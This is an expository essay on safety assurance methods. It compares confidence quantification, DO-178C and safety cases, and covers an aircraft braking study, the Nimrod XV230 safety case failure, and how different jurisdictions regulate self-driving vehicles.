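Many other researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers remained plausible. For nine methods, they found cases that gave implausible answers. They had no example they could reproduce for two of the others, and the example for the third was unsuitable for this kind of test.

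Three kinds of failure were particularly serious:

- An argument covers many hazards, and the evidence is good for all but one of them. The good results hide the bad one, and the overall confidence stays high.
- An argument has two claims, at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. If its author splits the stronger claim into ten parts, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% although nobody has learned anything new.
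- In one published method, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

The evidence for the methods was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged sample arguments, and the method's results differed from their judgements about as much as the students' repeated judgements differed from each other. But the researchers used the same data to set up the method and to test it. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate and the other eight were neutral, but the experts had only seen a presentation of it. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

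Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures come from applying arithmetic to unsound arguments. Under Assurance 2.0, developers would have to deal with the hazard that has poor evidence before anyone calculated anything. In the example with the list of hazards, their rules multiply by the confidence in the list, so the result falls from 89.9% to 0.009%. They consider the split claim contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each justify less confidence than one large one.

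This answers the extreme cases well. It is less convincing when reviewers wrongly accept a claim, because the calculation then starts from their mistake. The reply about split claims also relies on the assessors to lower the ten confidences, and the calculation was supposed to make that kind of judgement more reliable. More importantly, Graydon and Holloway had asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, and better answers to their examples do not replace those.

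Engineers who write and review safety cases seem to share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. That practitioner had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

Describing confidence in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. But they also describe the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where managers relied on numerical estimates that made the risk look small, while engineers had serious concerns about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold. Putting a number on confidence can help expose a disagreement, but it is dangerous when people use the number to override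 a specific doubt that nobody has answered.

### Uncertainty that has no reliable number

For machine learning, part of the difficulty is that several kinds of uncertainty are present at once. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) separates them using economist Sheila Dow's four-level scale. The examples here apply the scale to the sign detector.

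| Level | Source of uncertainty | Example | How a team can express it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | The detector misses a sign in some frames and finds it in others | A failure rate and its variation |
| 2 | Limited data about that rate | The team has only 59 images of fog | A confidence interval |
| 3 | Incomplete evidence | The images may not represent all British fog | A subjective judgement of how complete the evidence is |
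| 4 | Limited knowledge of how the whole situation works | Some condition that affects the detector may not be on the team's list | Mainly an argument in words |

The trial-count formula deals with the first two levels, where more images narrow the interval by an amount the team can calculate. At the third level, experts can still give probabilities, but Burton and Herd warn that these are uncertain and subjective. At the fourth, Burton and Herd think reliable numbers are no longer possible. Any probability assumes that somebody knows the range of possible outcomes. A team could ask how confident it is in that knowledge, then how confident it is in the answer, and so on without end.

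This is why a single percentage for the whole safety case is so hard to defend. It would have to combine a well-measured miss rate in fog with a guess about conditions nobody has thought of. The guess could easily affect the result more, just as the 1% chance of a wrong argument did in the calculation of overall risk.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about learned components, likewise call a calculus for combining such doubts "very much a research topic". They expect that in many situations engineers will deal with each defeater until the engineers judge that it no longer matters. When a decision needs a number, Bloomfield and Rushby advise putting it in the claim itself, for example that the detector misses fewer than one foggy sign in 20. The team then has to support that figure with evidence and a suitable statistical theory, and a reviewer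 can check both.

Burton and Herd also conclude that a strong argument needs both numerical evidence and reasoning in words, and that developers should keep revising it after release. The sign-detector team could publish an interval for its miss rate in fog and explain separately why it thinks its list of conditions is complete. If cars then began to miss signs in a condition not on the list, such as low sun on wet paint, the interval for fog might still be correct, but the team would have to reconsider the rest of the argument.

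## The two approaches compared on one aircraft braking system

Nobody can reliably calculate how much confidence either approach deserves, but we can also compare them by applying both to the same software. Hawkins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York did this in *Assurance cases and prescriptive software safety certification* (2013) with the software that controls an aircraft's wheel brakes. They justified it once with a safety case and once through DO-178C, aviation's list of objectives graded by level.

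Wheel brakes slow an aircraft after landing, while taxiing, and when the crew abandons a take-off. In a computer-controlled system, software turns the pilot's pressure on the pedals into hydraulic pressure at the wheels, and eases the pressure on any wheel that is about to skid. If the brakes fail on landing, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. If they come on by themselves late in a take-off, the aircraft may be unable to get airborne or stop in time.

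### Five criteria

To build a safety case for the brakes, engineers start with those hazards, work out how the software could contribute to them, and then look for evidence that it will not. In a DO-178C project, they start with the software's assurance level and the requirements that the aircraft's designers have set for the software. The York team compared the two results on five criteria.

| Criterion | What it asks | Judgement |
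|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Can a reader see what the evidence has to do with the aircraft's safety? | The safety case is clearer, because its argument connects the evidence to hazards |
| Rationale | Does anybody explain why the evidence is enough? | The safety case gives reasons, while DO-178C leaves most of them unstated |
| Ease of review | How easily can an assessor check the result? | Mixed: a safety case gives assessors reasons to examine, but they already know the DO-178C list |
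| Predictability | Can developers tell in advance what the authority will accept? | DO-178C is more predictable |
| Effort | How much work does each approach take? | A safety case adds the work of writing the argument, but most of the evidence is common to both |

All five are qualitative judgements about one system. The same researchers carried out both halves of the comparison, so what they learned from one could have helped them with the other. They were also committed to safety cases, and Kelly had done much of the early work on how to write them. Their verdict on predictability, which favours the other approach, is therefore more persuasive than their verdict on clarity. They did not measure the effort either approach took, so they could not say how much more a safety case would require.

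Argument patterns might make safety cases more predictable. In *Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues (2011) tried a set of them in two real-world case studies, checking, among other things, whether the patterns were flexible and whether they revealed assurance deficits. With a pattern that meets those criteria, developers know what to argue, but they still have to find out how much evidence their regulator will want to support the argument.

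How easy a review is depends heavily on the reviewer. Critics of safety cases say that a regulator who checks compliance with a list needs to understand only the methods on it, whereas one who reads safety cases must understand any method a developer might choose and also know some logic. Holloway and Johnson (2014), in *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence*, thought this sounded self-evident but wanted evidence. They proposed a survey of aviation regulators, followed by experiments on whether regulators can judge which of two arguments for the same conclusion is stronger, and whether they can assess an argument that does not rely on compliance with current standards. They doubted that enough regulators would ever take part. They advised regulators to keep the current approach if safety cases would weaken oversight, however attractive safety cases are in theory.

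### Nearly the same evidence

The York team also mapped the evidence from one approach to the other and found that following DO-178C produced nearly everything the safety case used. The main exception was the system *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from an event such as "no braking on landing" and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

DO-178C also required no explicit analysis of hazardous software failures. For the anti-skid function, someone doing that analysis would ask what happens if the software releases the brake on a wheel that is not skidding, or releases all the brakes at once. A team working only from the requirements would test that the software releases the brake on a skidding wheel, and how it responds to abnormal inputs, but might never consider the case where it releases all the brakes at once.

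This difference arises partly because the researchers compared a complete safety case with DO-178C alone, which is only one part of the justification for an aircraft's safety. Aircraft makers do draw fault trees, but in a separate safety assessment of the aircraft, under companion guidance. Holloway and Graydon remark that some critics of DO-178C seem unaware of how much it depends on that assessment. To make the comparison fairer, researchers would need to include the companion guidance and check whether the software team's tests address the dangerous branches of a fault tree that someone else drew.

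Because of this overlap, choosing one approach over the other would have made little difference to the amount of reviewing and testing on this system. But it would have changed how much the developers had to explain, and whether the software team itself looked for potentially dangerous failures.

The same may not hold for machine learning. DO-178C would not provide most of what a safety case for the stop-sign detector needs, such as evidence about the images.

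### Writing out the argument inside DO-178C

The York conclusion about rationale agrees with what Holloway and Graydon found when they reconstructed the argument in DO-178C, in a project begun in 2012. They used the document's own wording wherever they could, speculated as little as possible about the reasons behind it, and finished the argument before evaluating any of it. They followed these rules to avoid writing the argument they would have liked to find. An earlier attempt by the MITRE Corporation followed the chapters of DO-178B so closely that it mainly concluded that the document's considerations had been taken into account.

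At Level D, the main argument has only two premises, one about the high-level requirements and one about the finished program. A separate confidence argument covers planning, checks on the testing, version control, quality assurance and dealings with the authority. At Level C, Holloway and Graydon also put the low-level requirements in the confidence argument. DO-178C thus separates fairly cleanly into the two kinds of argument that Hawkins and colleagues proposed for safety cases in 2011, although its text mixes them.

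The reconstruction includes hardly any of the activities that DO-178C describes, because applicants may propose alternatives to them. This freedom makes DO-178C, at least as written, less prescriptive than its reputation suggests.

The reconstruction also qualifies the York verdict on predictability. Every branch of the argument ends in project documents, but DO-178C does not always require developers to show that these are complete, consistent or verifiable, and assessors may differ on whether to ask for that evidence. Holloway and Graydon suggest that these differences could explain some of the variation in effort that companies report, and that the unstated reasons behind the objectives could explain even more. An assessor who doesn't know why an objective exists has to guess how much evidence would satisfy it. For example, one objective calls for "accurate" requirements, but DO-178C does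 not define the word.

They concluded that regulators could probably develop an alternative set of objectives based entirely on safety cases. The FAA was already working on one as an optional route to approval, in which developers would argue that their systems have a minimal set of "overarching properties".

Graydon and Kelly, in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, applied the same idea to the Common Criteria, the security standard with graded levels. Rushby wrote in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, "We don't really know why DO-178C works". He thought this made it hard to predict how well the standard would work as conditions changed, for example when unmanned aircraft begin to share airspace with airliners.

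### Why accidents cannot settle it

Accidents are too rare for researchers to tell which approach is safer by counting them. Suppose that software built under one approach causes one accident in a billion flight hours, and software built under the other causes half as many. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 47 billion flight hours under each approach. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take nearly 16,000 years to fly the hours needed for one approach.

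Counting the faults that testers find has a similar problem. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out that developers of such software do not expect the final checks to reveal faults, or the software to fail in service. They propose instead to use experiments to test the reasoning from prior confidence in the software to a cautious prediction of failure-free operation.

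In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway drew on a 2014 workshop about how to find out whether safety standards work. They argue that people who trust software because it meets a standard whose effects are unknown are already running an experiment, but badly, because nobody has planned what data to collect. A better experiment first requires deciding what "work" means. The table lists the four main definitions the workshop produced and adds possible tests.

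| A standard works if it ... | Possible test |
|---|---|
| limits uncertainty about whether the software is safe | How often approved systems later turn out to have dangerous faults |
| prevents or catches particular mistakes | Whether teams using it notice that a restart can erase the memory of a failed sensor |
| makes developers more competent, or keeps incompetent ones out | Whether its users make fewer errors even when nobody checks their compliance |
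| gives certifiers leverage | How often a certifier obtains a safer design by threatening to withhold approval |

These definitions could lead to different judgments of the same standard. A vague list might guide developers poorly but still help a strong regulator insist on changes. Some workshop participants thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without their standards. If so, a standard would matter most for weaker teams, and a study that recruited only leading companies would underestimate its value.

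Researchers must also choose whether to study a standard's text, the way people apply it, or the "recipe" of techniques used to meet it. The recipe is the easiest to generalise from, since the same mix of reviews and tests can serve several standards. But the braking comparison suggests that a safety case and DO-178C can lead to much the same recipe, in which case a study of recipes could not distinguish them. Such a study would also miss any effect of outside scrutiny, since developers may do the same reviews more carefully when they know an independent certifier will examine their work.

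Graydon and Holloway describe more modest studies that could still reveal weaknesses. Researchers could check a condition necessary for a standard to work, for instance by asking many assessors to interpret the same objective. If the assessors disagreed widely, the standard could hardly produce consistent results, though agreement would not prove that it made anyone safer. Researchers could also test each technique separately, but a technique's value may depend on which others are used with it.

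### The evidence for safety cases

Safety cases have no better evidence behind them. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) called the evidence for the method's value "poor". The admission is notable because Habli and Hawkins, who both worked on the braking study, have spent years developing the method.

The main work Habli and colleagues found was *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017). It collected seven claims made for safety cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better, and offer a more efficient path to certification. The support for these claims came from published literature, little of it systematic, and from interviews in which practitioners described their own experience. Habli and colleagues considered reports of large projects that had used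 safety cases successfully to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

They think it is pointless to ask whether a safety case has any effect, because it at least costs money that a project could have spent on other safety work. The useful comparison is with the best alternative use of that money, which might be a more detailed and prescriptive standard for one industry. Graydon (2020), in *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, had turned the broad claims into narrower, testable ones, such as that one form of argument gives a particular group more of some benefit than an alternative does. Habli and colleagues welcomed this, but objected that such hypotheses omit the type of system and the setting, which may matter as much as the form of the argument.

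They also want researchers to study how a safety case might improve safety. Engineers may come to understand their system better by struggling to write the argument. If that is the source of the benefit, software that writes the argument for them would produce a tidier document but remove the benefit. If the benefit comes from giving reviewers a clear argument to challenge, automation might do no harm. The two explanations predict different results, so watching real teams at work could help decide between them.

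### Replacing process evidence with other kinds

For the braking system, both approaches used largely the same evidence. Standish (2020), in *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness*, investigated whether quite different evidence could serve the same purpose. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory sponsored the work, which concerns military software whose developers may lack full records of how they built it. Standish considered 13 kinds of evidence, including service history, the structure of the source code and the competence of staff.

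Experts judge the characteristics of each piece of evidence, and a computer model combines their judgements using *fuzzy logic*, which allows a statement such as "this evidence is trustworthy" to be partly true. A search program then looks for efficient mixes of evidence, and decision makers can consider the time and money each mix would need. Standish tried the method on several defence case studies and concluded that diverse evidence could achieve compliance equivalent to that of a full process-based approach.

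That is useful to a team deciding where to spend money next, because it compares different kinds of evidence on one scale. But the scores come from expert judgement, so the equivalence shows only that two packages of evidence can receive similar ratings. Someone would still have to check whether software with similar ratings has similar numbers of dangerous faults.

### An insulin pump that learns

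In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2020), Laher and Sujan describe a trial of an existing health standard, DCB0160, on a proposed system that uses machine learning. The standard sets out how healthcare organisations should manage the clinical risks of the technology they use. This process produces a safety case, so the standard combines fixed duties with a written justification.

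The trial concerned insulin for intensive-care patients at the Royal Derby Hospital. The project team mapped the existing process, in which a nurse works from a paper chart, and two possible replacements. In the more advanced replacement, a computer would monitor a patient's blood sugar, adjust the dose, and learn from the patient's responses. The computer would need a clinician's permission to go outside set limits.

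Laher and Sujan report that the standard's process worked without significant difficulty. The main hazards, too much or too little insulin, stayed the same at every level of automation, while the likely causes shifted from people to technology. New problems also appeared, such as nurses trusting the machine too readily or having to take over suddenly when it could not continue. They thought existing standards suited such systems reasonably well, with some modifications.

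This is encouraging about the search for hazards, where DO-178C had its largest gap in the braking comparison. It is much weaker evidence about the amount of assurance, because the team did a preliminary analysis of a future system and had no trained model whose errors it could count. The trial also did not compare the standard with an alternative. NHS Digital both publishes DCB0160 and ran the case study. It had earlier observed that healthcare organisations struggled with hazard analysis and safety cases even for ordinary software.

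### What a decisive experiment would measure

In a better experiment, the organisers would plant dangerous faults in a system and give that same system to many teams to assure. For the brakes, the faults might include a coding error, a requirement that is wrong in one rare situation, and a hazard missing from the safety assessment. For the sign detector, they might include a set of images with no fog. The organisers would randomly assign each team to follow a list of objectives, write a safety case, or do both. Another group could spend the same money on extra testing, to see whether either approach works better than the simplest alternative.

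The most important measurement would be how much danger remained when each team decided it had done enough. The organisers would let each team choose when to stop, then record the hours it had used and the faults it had left, weighting each fault by the harm it could do. Asking the teams to continue for another few hundred hours would show whether they had stopped too soon. Independent assessors who didn't know where the faults were would also decide whether to approve each system. The organisers could then count how many unsafe systems the assessors approved, how many safe ones they rejected, and how often two assessors agreed about the same documents.

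The size of the experiment depends on what the organisers count. Suppose 30% of teams using one approach leave a fatal fault, compared with 15% using the other. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 118 teams in each group. The organisers might need far fewer teams if each system contained 20 faults and they compared the average number found. If the approaches differed by three faults on average, and the typical spread among teams using the same approach was also three, about 16 teams in each group would be enough.

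Even 16 professional teams would be expensive, and companies are unlikely to pay to assure a full-sized system twice. Smaller systems and student volunteers would cost less, but the results might not apply to an airliner. The organisers could plant only the kinds of fault they had thought of, so the experiment would reveal little about the unforeseen faults that worry engineers most.

To reduce the practical obstacles, Graydon and Holloway suggest that companies could lend staff as experimental subjects, much as they already give staff time to review technical papers. A trusted intermediary could also collect fault records from competing companies and remove identifying details before passing the records to researchers. The records would cover full-sized systems and naturally occurring faults, but the companies would first have to agree on what counts as a fault and when to start recording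 faults.

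## Whether a written justification tests safety or only argues for it

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the main objection to the justification-based approach rests on how people reason and on what went wrong in particular projects. Its best-known advocate is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. Set out in full, the objection has four steps:

1. A safety case asks its authors to show that their system is safe.
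2. People who set out to show something tend to notice the evidence for it and overlook the evidence against it. Psychologists call this *confirmation bias*.
3. Every safety case is different, so reviewers cannot judge them consistently enough to correct the bias.
4. A persuasive safety case may therefore hide inadequate work.

The objection bears directly on how much work is enough, because biased authors will convince themselves too early and stop.

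### Whether the authors look for danger

In the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson contends that somebody can always argue that a system is safe, and produce evidence for it, whether or not it is. Leveson concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of an argument for safety. The first claim depends partly on how Leveson defines a "safety case", a term that *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) reserves for an argument for why the system is safe.

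The wording of a task can affect how hard a team tests. If a manager asks the sign-detector team to show that its detector works in fog, the team may film on mornings when the signs are still fairly easy to see. If the manager asks for the conditions in which the detector fails, the team will go out in the worst fog of the winter. In either case, the team could write that it had tested the detector in fog.

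But a safety case can also include a search for evidence that the system is unsafe. AMLAS, for example, tells the people who assemble verification images to look for realistic ways to make the detector fail. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recommends that a case also examine why the system may be unsafe. A developer can go further and commission a *countercase*, a full argument that the system is dangerous, and then assess how strong that argument is.

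It is less clear whether such measures remove the bias. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that producing an untainted safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli and colleagues reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the complaint that developers write them only at the end of a project, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism.

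Bias is also not unique to safety cases. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf don't suffer from it "in spades". Many of them work for the manufacturers, so they have some reason to want a design to pass. One possible answer is that a narrow question, such as whether tests ran every statement in the code, leaves less room for wishful thinking than a broad one about safety, although answering it also reveals less about safety.

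### Whether reviewers can judge one-off arguments

The third step comes from Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010), software engineers at McMaster University in Canada. In *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, they argue that regulators will not cope with hundreds of one-off safety cases, because a certifier who sees a different kind of evidence and argument each time has little chance to build up expertise. They think templates may help, but probably not enough.

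Maibaum and colleagues compare software with civil engineering. A Canadian code for concrete structures requires the concrete in thin shells to have a specified strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days. An inspector can test this by crushing a sample, and two inspectors will normally get much the same result. The code also sets some of the methods and assumptions for engineers' calculations. Maibaum and colleagues want software regulation to work like this, even if it sometimes slows innovation.

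That model is attractive but depends on knowledge that software engineers mostly lack. Maibaum and colleagues themselves say that software standards are generic, contain almost nothing about the product, and rest largely on anecdote. Nobody has a figure for sign detectors that is as informative as 20 megapascals is for concrete. Their argument is therefore a good reason to do the research such a code would need. It gives much less support to the existing lists of objectives, which mainly concern how developers work.

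### Fallacies in three real safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence about the quality of real safety arguments. They found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers independently read each argument and marked faulty reasoning, then agreed on a combined list.

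| Subject of the safety case | Fallacies found by reviewer A | Fallacies found by reviewer B | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in a Swiss clay formation | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Running European air traffic control as a single system | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The air traffic arguments had some serious gaps. One was meant to show that there was enough evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid, but three of its four supporting reasons were only that somebody had specified parts of the training, and a specification can be bad. Another was that the whole airspace would be safe because each region was. It left out handovers of aircraft between controllers in different regions, which can go wrong even if both regions follow their own rules.

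The counts need some care because 15 of the 29 fallacies in the first case were repeated uses of one faulty inference. Reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest, while reviewer B marked them all. Both air traffic cases were also preliminary. The waste case, which both reviewers found the most compelling, had only two fallacies, so a justification can be well argued. Greenwell and colleagues examined the form of the arguments and did not assess whether the systems were safe.

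The disagreement between the reviewers is at least as worrying as the totals. In the last case, reviewer A found ten fallacies and reviewer B found eight, but only four were on both lists, making 14 different fallacies in all. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they have not seen. B found four of A's ten, or 40%. If B's eight were also 40% of all the fallacies, there were about 20 in total, and both reviewers missed about six. Some fallacies are probably harder to spot than others, which would make the true number higher.

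That supports the claim that reviewers are inconsistent, though two people reading three documents are a very small sample. The study also made no comparison with prescriptive standards, whose reasoning is mostly unwritten, so reviewers cannot mark fallacies in it. And it could miss the worst effect of confirmation bias, because a developer who never looks for contrary evidence may produce an argument with no visible fallacy.

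### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British military patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. Designers had created the danger in stages, by fitting the original duct in about 1969, then adding an extra air-conditioning unit in about 1979 and a permanent refuelling system in about 1989.

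The aircraft had a safety case, which was supposed to find this sort of hazard. According to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. Three organisations were involved, and the Review's executive summary describes how each failed.

| Organisation | Role | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Carried out the first two phases | Left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not disclose the scale of this to its customer |
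| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | Managed the work and carried out the third phase | Put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and signed them off |
| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | Sent somebody inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, and approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports |

The fire risk from the duct was listed as Hazard H73, but BAE had not assessed it properly and left it among the unfinished entries. The ministry's team later classed it as "Tolerable", which the Review says it plainly was not. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, a hot air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which the Review says should have been a "wake up call".

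The staff who prepared the aircraft's safety case had much the kind of task that Leveson criticises. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights the Review's description of their work as "archaeological". They dug out old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they needed to do fresh analysis and look for gaps. Many of those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But about 20 of those years came before the permanent refuelling system was fitted, so they provided no evidence about that system's risks.

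### How much the Nimrod loss counts against safety cases

Leveson's slides say that the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says, more mildly, that the Review cited them as a major contributor and described a "culture of paper safety". The Review's summary does not support placing primary responsibility on safety cases or blaming the method itself. It criticises particular people and companies, the old design flaws, and years of reorganisation and cost-cutting at the ministry. It also says that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss.

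Haddon-Cave therefore recommended keeping safety cases, but having the ministry write them in-house and call them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists six principles, whose initials spell SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. The Review also called for an independent authority for military airworthiness. Haddon-Cave (2013) said in a speech to the oil industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, that the government had accepted almost all of the Review's 84 recommendations.

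No accident could ever count against safety cases if defenders called every failure a bad example of a good method, as they reasonably can with Nimrod. A regulator has to choose a method that ordinary organisations can carry out when they are short of money and time. The new Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* says that safety cases are "all too often" just a store of evidence, with no coherent thread connecting it to the claim. The authority still requires them because it holds that the operator understands the system best.

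A few fixed rules might have helped more than a better argument. A rule against signing any safety case with unclassified hazards would have stopped this one, and a rule that signatories must confirm they have read the reports might have stopped it too. Neither rule would have required a judgement about fuel or ducts, though people could still have evaded the first by classifying every hazard carelessly.

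### Box-ticking under either approach

The Review called the Nimrod safety case a "tickbox" exercise, a criticism people more often make of checklists. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* argues that prescriptive rules have the same weakness, because they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe, and that promise needs evidence too. Leveson's slides partly support this view, since they list a focus on compliance among the reasons safety work fails, but Leveson would put the effort into analysing hazards early and designing them out.

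The unwritten argument behind a list can also go out of date. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of standards that assume safety functions are simple, like a light barrier that stops a machine when someone reaches into it. A mobile robot that swerves around people has to predict where they will go, and may meet a cyclist its designers never considered.

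Learned models also have higher error rates than IEC 61508 allows at its strictest level, where the target for a function used only on demand is one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned models on common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. A new table of techniques for machine learning would not by itself close that gap. Adler and Klaes therefore prefer an assurance case that explains why the chosen measures suffice for the particular system, including any protection outside the model.

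### Reviewers who try to break the argument

Wilkinson, who spent ten years regulating North Sea oil and gas for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and sees a strong regulator as the answer. Britain introduced safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Wilkinson reports that the British and Australian systems rely on regulators to challenge safety cases rigorously. Staff at these regulators seem to have had higher status and salaries than their American counterparts.

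Whether that has made platforms safer is disputed. Leveson wrote in a 2011 paper that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that the paper gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support the claim. Major accidents are too rare to settle the matter. Wilkinson relies partly on a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. The review found mixed views on safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits were worth the cost.

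QinetiQ's role showed that a reviewer needs more than formal independence. A reviewer also needs time to read the evidence, the authority to refuse approval, and preferably a different task from the people who wrote the safety case. Leveson's slides describe an assessment of an American missile defence system by people who were not advocating its approval. They looked for ways it might launch by accident and found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. Leveson invented the technique and is the source for this account, but it shows what people can find when their job is to look for danger. Searching a safety case for defeaters gives reviewers a similar job.

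Adding reviewers helps only if they notice different things. If three reviewers each had an independent 40% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 78%. If all three had the same training and the same blind spot, that chance would be little better than 40%.

### Set questions for the person receiving the assurance

*Sufficient Assurance?* (Spriggs, 2019) advises customers and regulators on whether to accept a safety case, whereas most guidance covers how to write one. Spriggs says that readers of a safety case should expect a correct description of the system and its setting, clear claims, definitions of words such as "safe", valid arguments with their assumptions, supporting evidence, and a list of known problems. He advises rejecting a document that lacks clear claims, arguments or pertinent evidence. Spriggs presented the advice again in *Assurance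 in a Connected World* (2020), an Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) webinar for independent safety assessors.

These questions would have been useful to the people who received the Nimrod safety case.

| Question for the reader to ask | What the answer would have been |
|---|---|
| Does the document describe its unresolved issues? | BAE did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified |
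| Does the evidence fully support each claim? | No proper assessment supported any claim about the hot duct |
| Has anyone looked for evidence against the claims? | A duct on another Nimrod had ruptured in November 2004 |
| Did the reader see the argument as it developed? | The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ did not read them at all |

Spriggs recommends reviewing the argument in stages, because a document that arrives just before a deadline is hard to reject. If the argument is detailed in some places and thin in others, the authors may have run out of time or be glossing over something. Spriggs also warns that a skilful author may make readers so confident that they miss an omission. Missing evidence can be more serious than contrary evidence, which usually refutes only one smaller claim, so the authors can repair the argument.

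Asking every developer the same questions makes reviews more consistent and helps a regulator learn across many cases. It only partly answers the objection from Maibaum and colleagues, because two readers could still disagree about whether the evidence "fully" supports a claim. The SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) also includes a step-by-step process for reviewing arguments, which gives reviewers some common practice to build on.

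### Who decides for self-driving vehicles

Governments now have to make such judgements about cars without drivers, and they have divided the decision in different ways.

| Rules | Who decides that the assurance is enough | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer at federal level, and state agencies where a state requires permits | Already in operation |
| United Nations regulation on automated driving systems | A national approval authority | Adopted in June 2026, but not yet in force |
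| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The Secretary of State for Transport | Law since May 2024, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover things like brakes and crash protection but do not test how well software drives. The federal safety agency, NHTSA, mostly acts once vehicles are on the road, by collecting crash reports and ordering recalls. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety case and safety management. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, proposed making a safety case compulsory.

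Some states do more, including California, which requires a permit before a company can operate cars without a human driver and can withdraw that permit. In October 2023, its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The department said Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.

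The UN regulation requires approval before sale in the countries that apply it. Governments have six months to object to a new regulation, so it should take effect around January 2027. The authority can check the claims in the manufacturer's safety case against the audits, tests and in-service reports that the regulation also requires. This addresses the objection about bias better than a document review could, but it addresses the objection about consistency less well, because authorities in two countries may disagree about when a risk is "unreasonable". The United States has not joined the agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. It belongs to a parallel agreement that leaves each country to write the agreed rules into its own law.

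Britain's Act requires the Secretary of State to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. A careful driver is presumably not drunk, exhausted or speeding, so this should be a higher standard than the average driver meets. The Act does not define it as a crash rate or a number of test miles. The department began collecting evidence on what the principles should contain in June 2025, and planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026, ahead of the full scheme.

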